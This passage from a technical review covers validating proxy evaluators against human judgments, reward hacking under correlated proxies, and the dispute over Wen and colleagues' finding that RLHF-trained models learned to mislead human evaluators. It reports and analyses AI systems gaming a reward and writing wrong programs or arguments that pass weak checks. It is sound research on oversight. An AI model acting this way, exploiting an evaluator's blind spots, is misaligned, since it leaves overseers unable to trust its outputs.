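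| Wrong programs approved, out of 60 | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong programs that the student approved too | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Raw agreement with the student | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| Correlation with the student | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Kappa on wrong programs only | 0 | 0.40 | −0.03 |

Raw agreement and correlation do not distinguish the full suite from the two easy tests. But the two easy tests make 15 of the student's 18 mistakes, while the full suite makes none of them. The labeller with random errors has the same false positive rate as the student but shares only five of the student's mistakes, about as many as would be expected by chance.

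A builder should therefore measure agreement on wrong outputs separately. The two-test rule approves half of the wrong programs, so by chance it would approve 9 of the 18 that fooled the student. It approves 15, and kappa on the wrong programs is 0.40. A good benchmark is the kappa between two students on the same programs, because students also differ in which faults they overlook.

The comparison should also report the false positive rate and the share of correct outputs rejected separately. In the table, the student has a false positive rate of 30% and rejects 10% of correct programs, while the rule based on two easy tests has a false positive rate of 50% and rejects no correct programs. The rule is too lenient in both respects, which the 78% agreement figure does not show. A third test might lower the false positive rate, but no number of tests will make the rule reject correct programs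 as the student does.

Breaking down the results by type of error shows what to change in the stand-in. Suppose that of the 60 wrong programs, 20 are too slow, 20 look up a position outside a list, and 20 mishandle a special case. The student approves 10 of the slow programs, 1 with a lookup error and 7 with a special-case error, while the rule based on two easy tests approves 14, 10 and 6. The rule roughly matches the student on slow programs and special cases, but it misses half of the lookup errors, which the student nearly always finds by reading the code. Adding an automatic check for lookup errors would help more than adding tests. With only 20 programs of each type, though, these rates are rough. A rate of 35%, for example, has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

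Wen and colleagues report none of these breakdowns for their rule. The paper's only evidence that the rule reproduces the students' mistakes as well as their correct verdicts is that 0.59 is higher than 0.49.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

A stand-in can also look good because people disagree. Elangovan and colleagues compared human labels with those of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, on a task where five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another. Across all the items in one dataset, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the model's most frequent answer, so the model appeared to be as good as a person.

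The result changed when they grouped the items by how far people agreed.

| Items | Share of dataset | Alpha among people | Alpha between human and model majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model did better than people on the disputed items and worse on the clear ones. When all five people had given an item the same label, the model gave a different one 11% of the time in the first dataset and 20% of the time in the second.

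Part of this pattern comes from the method. Alpha among people is 1.00 on the unanimous items because the researchers selected them for unanimity, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The comparison also sets agreement between individuals against agreement between two majorities, which are less noisy. But the disagreement on clear items is real, and it was not visible in the overall figure. A simulation by Elangovan and colleagues shows how such a figure can mislead. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third label chosen by coin toss always matches one of them, so random labels can seem to agree reasonably well with people when a dataset contains many disputed items.

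The most important clear cases for testing a stand-in are wrong programs that every evaluator approves. A faithful stand-in should share this blind spot and approve nearly all of them. When evaluators disagree about a program, a single mismatch with one of them is very weak evidence against the stand-in.

### Which people the stand-in matches

Agreement also depends on whose judgments the stand-in is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A language model with 32 billion parameters gave each summary one score per quality. Depending on the quality, the correlation between its scores and the experts' average ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, while the correlation with the crowdworkers' average ratings ranged from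 0.03 to 0.07.

The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at more than 0.6, and the agreement ceiling for their panel was about 0.91. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. The largest model's correlation with the experts averaged 0.55, against 0.13 for a model 64 times smaller, but model size made almost no difference to agreement with the crowdworkers.

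Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system had written it. The experts' ratings did differ between systems. The study can't show why, because the two groups differed in working conditions as well as skills. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. The study also covers only one dataset, because few datasets keep the ratings of two separate groups.

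A high ceiling therefore means only that the members of one group agree with one another. The ceiling of 0.79 for the two-test rule applies to the students in Wen and colleagues' study, and professional programmers or hurried customers might share quite different judgments. When reporting a correlation, a builder should state who the evaluators were, and should measure it again before using the stand-in for any other group.

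Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, raise a further objection to judging automatic evaluators by their correlation with human judgments. Those judgments may measure quality poorly, and an automatic score that correlates with them may then be poor for the same reason. This is a serious problem for measuring quality, but it matters less for a stand-in unless someone reads its approvals as evidence that outputs are correct.

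Chehbouni and colleagues also found that researchers often give people and language models different tasks. For the same set of news summaries, people rated five summaries together on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies asked language models to rate one summary at a time, sometimes from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and with different definitions of fluency. A low correlation with the human ratings might then be due to the different tasks. A prompted stand-in should receive the same instructions and scale as the human evaluators.

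### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measures has a natural passing mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test works equally well for a rule based on habits. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have judged.

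1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the stand-in, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person set aside.
2. Count how often the stand-in's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the stand-in's. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to decide whether the stand-in's count, as a proportion of items, is higher than the person's minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the stand-in's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
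4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people for whom the stand-in passed. It needs to be at least 0.5.

Suppose three students and a stand-in have judged 100 programs, and the test sets the first student aside. The stand-in and this student tie on 78 programs. The stand-in matches the other two students better on 10, and the student matches them better on 12. Ties count for both, so the proportions are 0.88 for the stand-in and 0.90 for the student. With ε at 0.15, the p-value is 0.003 and the stand-in beats this student. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.046, which is too high after correction for three tests. Because the choice of ε can decide the outcome, the builder should choose ε before seeing any data.

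With three people giving yes-or-no verdicts, many ties are inevitable. When the two remaining students disagree about a program, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the stand-in and the student it is compared with score the same. Their scores can differ only on programs where the two remaining students agree.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. In one set of medical images, every model that could process images passed on colour, but they had trouble with shape.

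Calderon and colleagues prove that, for a task with fixed categories, the best possible judge under the test always gives the majority verdict. Such a judge is more consistent than any real person. Passing the test therefore can't show that a stand-in reproduces the variation between evaluators, which is a drawback if the stand-in needs to do so.

### Testing without shared evaluators

Wen and colleagues assigned programs to students at random, as many studies do, so no fixed group judged every program. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that works with such data. Each item needs at least three human verdicts, which can come from anyone.

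The test draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human verdicts for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts, replaces one of the three at random with the stand-in's verdict, and calculates alpha again. By default, the mixed panel's alpha can be lower by up to 10% of the human panel's disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The test repeats this several hundred times, and the stand-in passes if the mixed panel stays within that limit in more than 95% of the repetitions.

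We can roughly estimate from the published correlations how the two-test rule would do. If approval rates are similar, alpha is close to the correlation, so three students would have an alpha of about 0.63 and the allowance would be 0.037. Replacing one student with the stand-in leaves one pair of students, who correlate at 0.63, and two student/stand-in pairs, which correlate at 0.59. The average is about 0.60, a loss of 0.027. The rule would pass, but by so little that a study of 100 programs probably couldn't confirm it. The full test suite, with its correlation of 0.49, would lower the average to 0.54 and fail.

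Omar and colleagues simulated tasks with four possible labels. With 100 items, their test accepted 88% of the automatic annotators that were more accurate than the human ones, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. Tasks with only two labels need more items. They also tested 18 language models on 20 real datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass.

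The test is unsuitable when people barely agree with each other. A labeller that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

In one set of images with known correct labels, language models that were at least as accurate as people passed in 8 of 9 cases, while less accurate models passed in none of 36. This is reassuring for someone who wants good labels, but less so for someone who wants human errors, because an automatic checker can pass by being right more often than people. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant that also fails a stand-in if it is so consistent that it makes the panel agree too much. Neither variant measures which outputs the stand-in gets wrong, so a builder still needs the separate comparison on wrong outputs.

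### A validation procedure

The builder should finish the stand-in and write down the passing criteria before collecting any validation data. For example, the criteria might require that the stand-in passes Omar and colleagues' test with the default allowance, that its false positive rate is within ten percentage points of the evaluators', and that its kappa with an evaluator on wrong outputs is at least two thirds of the kappa between evaluators. The thresholds depend on what the stand-in is for. A study of blind spots needs strict criteria for wrong outputs, while a rehearsal of an experiment may need only the right error rates.

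The outputs should come from problems that were not used in the pilot or to adjust the rule, and they should include enough wrong programs to estimate the false positive rate. With 150 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 30% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 65% of the base model's programs are wrong, getting 150 wrong ones takes about 230 programs. Collecting three verdicts on each means 690 verdicts, or 115 hours of work at ten minutes per verdict, which is a large fraction of the time spent on Wen and colleagues' entire human study. A builder who doesn't have that much evaluator time could oversample wrong programs and then weight the results to restore the natural mix.

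The evaluators should also be new, recruited from the same pool as the pilot's participants and working under the conditions of the real evaluation. If the pilot's participants also judge the new programs, a good result may mean only that the stand-in has copied those individuals. The exception is a stand-in for a fixed team, which should be tested against that team's members. Thirty evaluators could each give 23 of the 690 verdicts, with programs assigned at random and nobody judging the same problem twice.

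The builder should resample both people and programs when calculating confidence intervals. It also helps to compare the full test suite and a trivial rule, such as approving every program that runs without crashing, with the human judgments in the same way. If the stand-in doesn't match human judgments of wrong programs clearly better than both do, the pilot study has added little.

If a stand-in fails, the validation data will show what to change. Once those data have been used to revise it, the new version needs to be tested on another fresh set of programs. A pass applies only to the group of evaluators and the model whose outputs were tested. Anyone who then trains a model on the stand-in's verdicts should also collect human verdicts on the trained model's outputs, because a proxy's correlation with the true reward can break down under optimization, as *Correlated Proxies* describes.

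## Why agreement can fail once a model is trained on the stand-in

A correlation describes only the outputs it was measured on. A builder measures a stand-in's agreement on the base model's programs, but training then shifts the model toward whatever programs the stand-in rewards. An error that was too rare to affect the correlation can become the model's usual output.

Reward models have the same problem. Researchers usually rate a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of benchmark outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only outputs from the current version of the model being trained, so its accuracy on other outputs may be misleading.

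### A rare error that becomes common

Suppose a base model writes 1,000 programs and the stand-in runs two easy tests on each. Twenty of the programs are wrong but pass both tests because they fail only on larger inputs. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if training made such programs common.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 400 | 300 |
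| Wrong programs that fail an easy test | 580 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass both easy tests | 20 | 600 |
| Programs the stand-in approves | 420 | 900 |
| Stand-in's false positive rate | 3% | 86% |
| Correlation between stand-in and correctness | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The stand-in runs the same tests throughout training, but its correlation with correctness falls because wrong programs that pass those tests grow from 2% of the output to 60%. A validation study of 250 base-model programs would have included about five of them.

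Training can favor these small-input programs even though they get the same reward as correct ones. If it made all approved programs more frequent by the same factor, only 20 in 420 would be wrong, and correctness would rise to 95%. But handling only small inputs gets rewarded on many problems, while the right method for the cinema puzzle is little use elsewhere. And if a problem is too hard for the base model to solve, small-input programs may be the only ones that get any reward.

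A graded score can favour a bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Share of base model's outputs | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

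Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 over the base model's outputs. But a model that maximises the reward always gives answer C, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures in learned rewards to strong optimisation, which pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. The two-test rule, however, has no training data. It fails because neither of its tests uses a large input, and more examples of small-input programs would not change that.

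### Which gap widens

Training can widen the gap between the stand-in and people, the gap between people and the truth, or both. Suppose students read the code of the 600 small-input programs and reject them. The stand-in no longer matches the students, and a builder who collects a few new human verdicts will notice. If the students instead run only two easy inputs, they agree perfectly with the stand-in, approving the same 900 programs, including 600 of the 700 wrong ones.

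New human verdicts alone therefore can't show that training has gone well. The builder also has to compare the trained model's outputs with the best available standard, such as the full test suite.

### Why correlations do not chain

The stand-in's correlation with a student's verdict was 0.59, and the student's correlation with correctness was 0.49. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that the stand-in correlates with correctness at about 0.29. However, two correlations r₁ and r₂ only limit the third to the range

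r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

which here is 0.29 ± 0.70, or from about −0.41 to 0.99. Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of an angle. The stand-in lies 54° from the student and the truth lies 61° from the student, so the stand-in and the truth could be as close as 7° or nearly 115° apart. Near the top of the range, the stand-in follows the truth almost perfectly and the student's own errors explain both lower figures. Near the bottom, the stand-in agrees with the student mainly where the student is wrong.

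Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1. Since the students' correlation is 0.49, the stand-in would have to correlate with a student's verdict at more than 0.87 to meet this condition. The agreement ceiling is 0.79, so even a perfect copy of the students' shared judgment would fall short.

Yes-or-no verdicts can narrow the range. If the stand-in, the student and the truth each approved half of the programs, the student would disagree with the stand-in on 20.5% of them and with the truth on 25.5%. The stand-in and the truth would then disagree on between 5% and 46%, so their correlation would be between 0.08 and 0.90, which is still too wide a range to be much use.

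For the two-test rule, the builder can do better, because every correct program passes both tests. If c is the share of programs that are correct and f is the rule's false positive rate, its correlation with correctness is

√(c(1 − f) / (c + (1 − c)f))

The correlation is positive whenever some programs are correct and the rule rejects at least one wrong program, and it stays positive after training. In the invented example, it is still 0.22 when correctness has fallen by ten percentage points, so a positive correlation offers little protection against a drop in correctness.

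*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, monitors training by tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. The correlation stays near 1 when the reward is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. For the two-test rule, the builder should look for a large fall instead, because the correlation can't be negative if the suite is right. The correlation also becomes undefined once the rule approves everything. The paper's second measure avoids this by rescaling the gain in true reward and subtracting it from the gain in proxy reward. It sets the scale from the first tenth of training, assuming the two rewards still rise together then.

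### A definition and a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses correlation to define reward hacking. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy (a rule for choosing actions, here the model) produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

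The first part excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. Training a model to maximise that would do harm, but nobody would call it a proxy. The second part sets a clear threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars try to reduce commuting times, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The cars optimised for average speed block the slip road so that motorway traffic flows freely, and the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

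This threshold is lower than the one used so far for reward hacking. Under that earlier definition, a model that earns more reward while its correctness stays the same is not hacking the reward, even if its errors have become harder to spot.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

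- π₀ is the base model and π is the trained model.
- R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy, which here is the stand-in's verdict.
- J(π, R) is the average of reward R over the outputs of model π.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base model's outputs.
- r is the correlation between the two rewards over the same outputs.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved. For each output of the trained model, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model. The average of these ratios minus 1 is χ².

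The left side is the true gain in standard deviations, and the first term in the square brackets is the proxy's gain, also in standard deviations. The theorem requires that the trained model never produces anything the base model could not.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Over the base model's outputs, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Changing how often each output occurs can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain, and any further gain must come from the true reward.

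A model that stops producing half its outputs and doubles the frequency of the rest has a χ² of 1. By the same argument, the proxy itself can then rise by at most one standard deviation.

| r | Proxy gain above which true improvement is certain | Largest true gain the theorem can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

All gains are in standard deviations, for χ² = 1. At r = 0.59, the theorem guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy's gain exceeds 81% of its maximum.

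In the invented example, r is 0.96, but small-input programs have become 30 times as common. If the programs in each group all changed in frequency by the same factor, χ² is 17.2. The proxy has gained 0.97 standard deviations, but it would need to gain more than 1.17 to guarantee that correctness has risen. The theorem guarantees only that correctness has fallen by no more than about ten percentage points, and the actual drop was almost exactly that large.

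The r in this theorem is the correlation with the true reward. The published 0.59 is a correlation with a student's verdict, so anyone who uses it for r is treating that verdict as the true reward. The theorem could then guarantee more approval from students, which a model can also gain by writing programs that fool them. For the two-test rule, the builder can calculate the right r by running the full suite on the base model's programs. In other fields, the builder needs expert verdicts.

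A positive guarantee may also be impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a policy could improve both rewards but no policy can raise the lower limit above zero.

### The language-model experiment

The theorem suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The higher the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of training in five settings, including RLHF. In the RLHF setting, the language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, trained on AlpacaFarm's preference data. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of the true reward.

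| Training | Median true reward over five runs |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The chi-squared penalty helped mostly by preventing the collapse. It raised the base model's score by only 0.57, whereas training without a penalty lowered it by 7.21. The KL penalty, the usual choice in RLHF, did nearly as well at its best setting but was harder to tune. Of nine penalty strengths, five improved on the base model with chi-squared and two with KL.

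The larger reward model is only a substitute for the truth, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the trained models' answers against the base model's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of the time in every run. With the KL penalty, four runs avoided reward hacking, but the model from the fifth won only 12% of the time. The researchers found the best penalty strengths by comparing true rewards, which a developer without access to those rewards can't do.

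### How the two penalties differ

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio that appears in χ². Because a logarithm grows slowly, KL rises fairly little when a rare output becomes very common. In the invented example, making all approved programs more frequent gives a KL of 0.87 and a χ² of 1.4. The harmful change gives a KL of 1.78, about twice as high, and a χ² of 17.2, about 12 times as high. The theorem uses the square root of χ², which is still 3.5 times as high for the harmful change.

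For some rewards, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. A model can then get an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error, while staying very close to the base model and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the model more useful. The open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

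*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that penalties based on Rényi divergence rule out this runaway reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, so the result also supports the chi-squared penalty.

The two-test rule avoids this failure because its reward never exceeds 1. But its errors depend on quality, since they occur only on wrong programs. A limited reward can still favour the wrong output, as in the example with answers A, B and C.

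### Why a penalty leaves the blind spot in place

A penalty for moving away from the base model depends on how unusual an output was for that model, not on whether the output is wrong. Programs that work only on small inputs still earn full reward. The penalty is as large for a correct method that the base model hardly ever used as for an equally rare trick.

In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 produces a model that gives answer A 90% of the time and answer C 10%. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.85, so the penalty works by that measure. But answer C, the worst of the three, is five times as common as before because it still has the highest reward.

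The penalty helps even less if the base model already makes the error often. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 programs are correct, 200 are small-input programs and 400 fail an easy test. If training only makes the approved programs more frequent, the model will produce 667 correct and 333 small-input programs per 1,000, with a χ² of only 0.67. Correctness has risen by 27 percentage points, so this is not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. But the stand-in's false positive rate has risen from 33% to 100%, because it can't detect any of the remaining errors.

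A KL penalty also makes the trained model's quality depend on the base model's. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that KL penalties can produce a good model if the starting policy is good enough. Where no such policy exists, they propose correcting the reward using people's preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. This addresses the cause more directly, but if the preferences come from evaluators who run two easy tests, the corrected reward will still miss the errors those tests miss.

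### Training against the worst possible truth

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. For each candidate policy, their method finds the one under which the policy would do worst. It then trains the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. If G is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the true gain in the worst case is

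rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This guarantee becomes positive at the same proxy gain as the limit in *Correlated Proxies*, so at r = 0.59 and χ² = 1 the proxy still has to gain more than 0.81. Above that point, this guarantee is larger. If the proxy gains the full 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 in *Correlated Proxies*.

Liu and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with the same sizes of proxy and "true" reward model. The base model's true reward was 15.97. Their robust method raised it to 16.32, and the chi-squared method raised it to 16.51. In the worst case, the robust method scored −0.10 and the chi-squared method scored −1.84, on a scale where the base model scores 0. The robust method gave up some actual reward to protect against other possible true rewards, but its worst case was still slightly below the base model.

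The method depends heavily on the value of r, which the developer must supply. In one simulation, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The base policy's true reward was 5.96. Training with r set to 0.4 raised it to 8.24, but training with r set to 0.7 reduced it to 0.16. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. If true rewards are available for a sample of outputs, they suggest estimating r from that sample and using the lower end of the confidence interval. For a measured correlation of 0.59 over 250 independent programs, the lower end is 0.50, which raises the required proxy gain from 0.81 to 0.87.

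The guarantee also does not cover actions the base policy never took, because the correlation does not limit how bad those actions could be. In the traffic and tomato simulations, policies trained with the chi-squared method still started taking such actions, partly because the network that estimates the probability ratios had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem.

Considering every correlated reward is also too cautious for the two-test rule. Most of those rewards would rate some programs that fail an easy test as good, although the builder knows that all such programs are wrong. Liu and colleagues' version considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulation, which reduces needless caution when the features are well chosen. In two simulations, its worst-case results got worse when the true reward included a feature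 that the proxy had left out, and a stand-in's blind spot is such a feature.

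## The experiments on training with a stand-in, and the dispute over them

Wen and colleagues trained a model on their two-test rule and paid people to judge its programs. People approved more programs than before the training, but hardly more of the programs were correct. A later review of the study's code found serious faults in its experiments on reading questions and a milder one in the programming experiment.

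### How the study worked

For programming, the researchers made their base model by training DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They then trained it further on 2,165 problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more likely while limiting how far each update changes the model. The reward was the stand-in's verdict. After training, only real people judged the programs.

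Ten students judged the programs. Each practised on ten programs first, then had ten minutes for each one they judged. The interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. They didn't know which model had written each program, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

On 200 of the study's 250 problems, the base model's and the trained model's programs were either both right or both wrong, with about as many problems of each kind. On the other 50, only one program was right. About half of the programs were therefore correct, a larger share than the base model normally achieves, so Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for ordinary output. They calculated the false positive rate only on problems where both programs were wrong, so that it couldn't change simply because the trained model failed on different problems.

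The reading experiments had a similar design. The researchers started with LLaMA-2-7B, which they had trained on 531 examples of answers with supporting arguments. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They saw the model's argument and the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The rewards came from reward models fitted to human labels, so these runs did not test a stand-in built from checking habits.

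### More approval without more correctness

| | Programming | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 14.3 points | 9.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% to 45.7% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% to 47.9% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 90% | 76% | 71% |
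| p-value for the rise in error rate | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. In programming, the students approved about 14 more programs in every 100 and made about 14 more mistakes. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

An error rate of 45.7% is not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. If about 35% of the programs were correct, as in the review's test of the base model, a student who rejected every program would have had an error rate of only about 35%.

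The false positive rate is less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes from only about 100 problems. Assuming the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval for the 18.3-point rise runs from about 5 to 32 points. The true interval is probably wider, because there were only ten students.

After training, the model's wrong programs more often passed the tests that students wrote themselves. Training had not used these tests, so what the model learned from the stand-in's two easy tests carried over to people who check in a similar way. Students who approved a wrong program were mostly 75% confident, while the evaluators on the reading task more often approved wrong answers with full confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

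### Other explanations for the result

The students spent slightly longer judging the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, which suggests that they did not put in less effort.

Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, so a few unusually gullible evaluators are unlikely to have produced the result. The p-value of 0.049 comes from a t-test, which uses the size of each student's change. A simpler test uses only the direction of each change. If each student had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would have changed in the same direction only about 2% of the time. Neither test can show whether a second training run would have had the same effect, because all ten students judged programs from the same trained model.

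In the most informative check, Wen and colleagues trained another model on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed the full test suite. They collected human verdicts on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the two-test rule. The students' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right. This suggests that the extra errors under the two-test rule came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

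In the reading version of this check, evaluators often chose "unsure". The reward had depended only on the answer, so the model was not rewarded for better explanations, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. An accurate reward for answers therefore did not make the answers easy to check.

### The critique

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, the review of the study's code mentioned earlier. ICLR Blogposts published a version in April 2026. The reviewers had planned to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, they found that a trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The base model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

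Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the code. First, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could not check the argument against the passage, so they could reward only how convincing it sounded.

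With both faults present, the model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. So arguing more persuasively was almost the only way left to earn more reward. Wen and colleagues presented their study as evidence about standard training, in contrast to earlier experiments that set out to produce misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues argue that these faults make the study more like those earlier experiments.

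They then corrected the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the extra text.

| Run | Text available | Model | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
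| Original setup, repeated | Shortened for the model, none for the reward model | Llama 2 | Fell slightly |
| Corrected setup | Full passage for both | Llama 3.1 | Rose to just over 70% |
| New model and prompts only | Shortened for the model, none for the reward model | Llama 3.1 | Stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing |

In the corrected run, accuracy and reward rose together. The review gives the increase as 49% to 72% in one place and 36% to 70% in another, but both increases are large. The original reading result therefore cannot show what this kind of training does when the model and the reward model have the text they need.

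Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but when they removed the text again in the third run, accuracy still did not fall. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference too. The team didn't test these separately, partly because each run with full passages took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible. But they count reward hacking only when correctness falls. If the reward rose in the third run while accuracy stayed near chance, that would still be reward hacking in the broader sense used here.

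The corrected run also had no human evaluators. The model learned to answer more questions correctly, but about 30% of its answers were still wrong, and nobody tested whether people would have caught those errors more or less often than the base model's. Chandna and colleagues call their evidence partial. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how much can be concluded from this study about the size of the problem in practice.

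### The reply

The December version of the review includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the reward models were flawed by design, because they wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision. They did not prompt the models to deceive people, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it, so they still describe the effect on human evaluators as unintended, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

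They defend the shortened inputs by saying that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates text and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had also used judges who could not read the full text.

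This is a reasonable defence, since a study of oversight failures needs a flawed reward. But the flaws should resemble those of the evaluators. The people in this study had the passage for three minutes and could look up a claim or two, but the reward models could not look anything up. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations. The paper itself did not mention the shortened passages or the missing text, so readers could not have judged how realistic the setup was.

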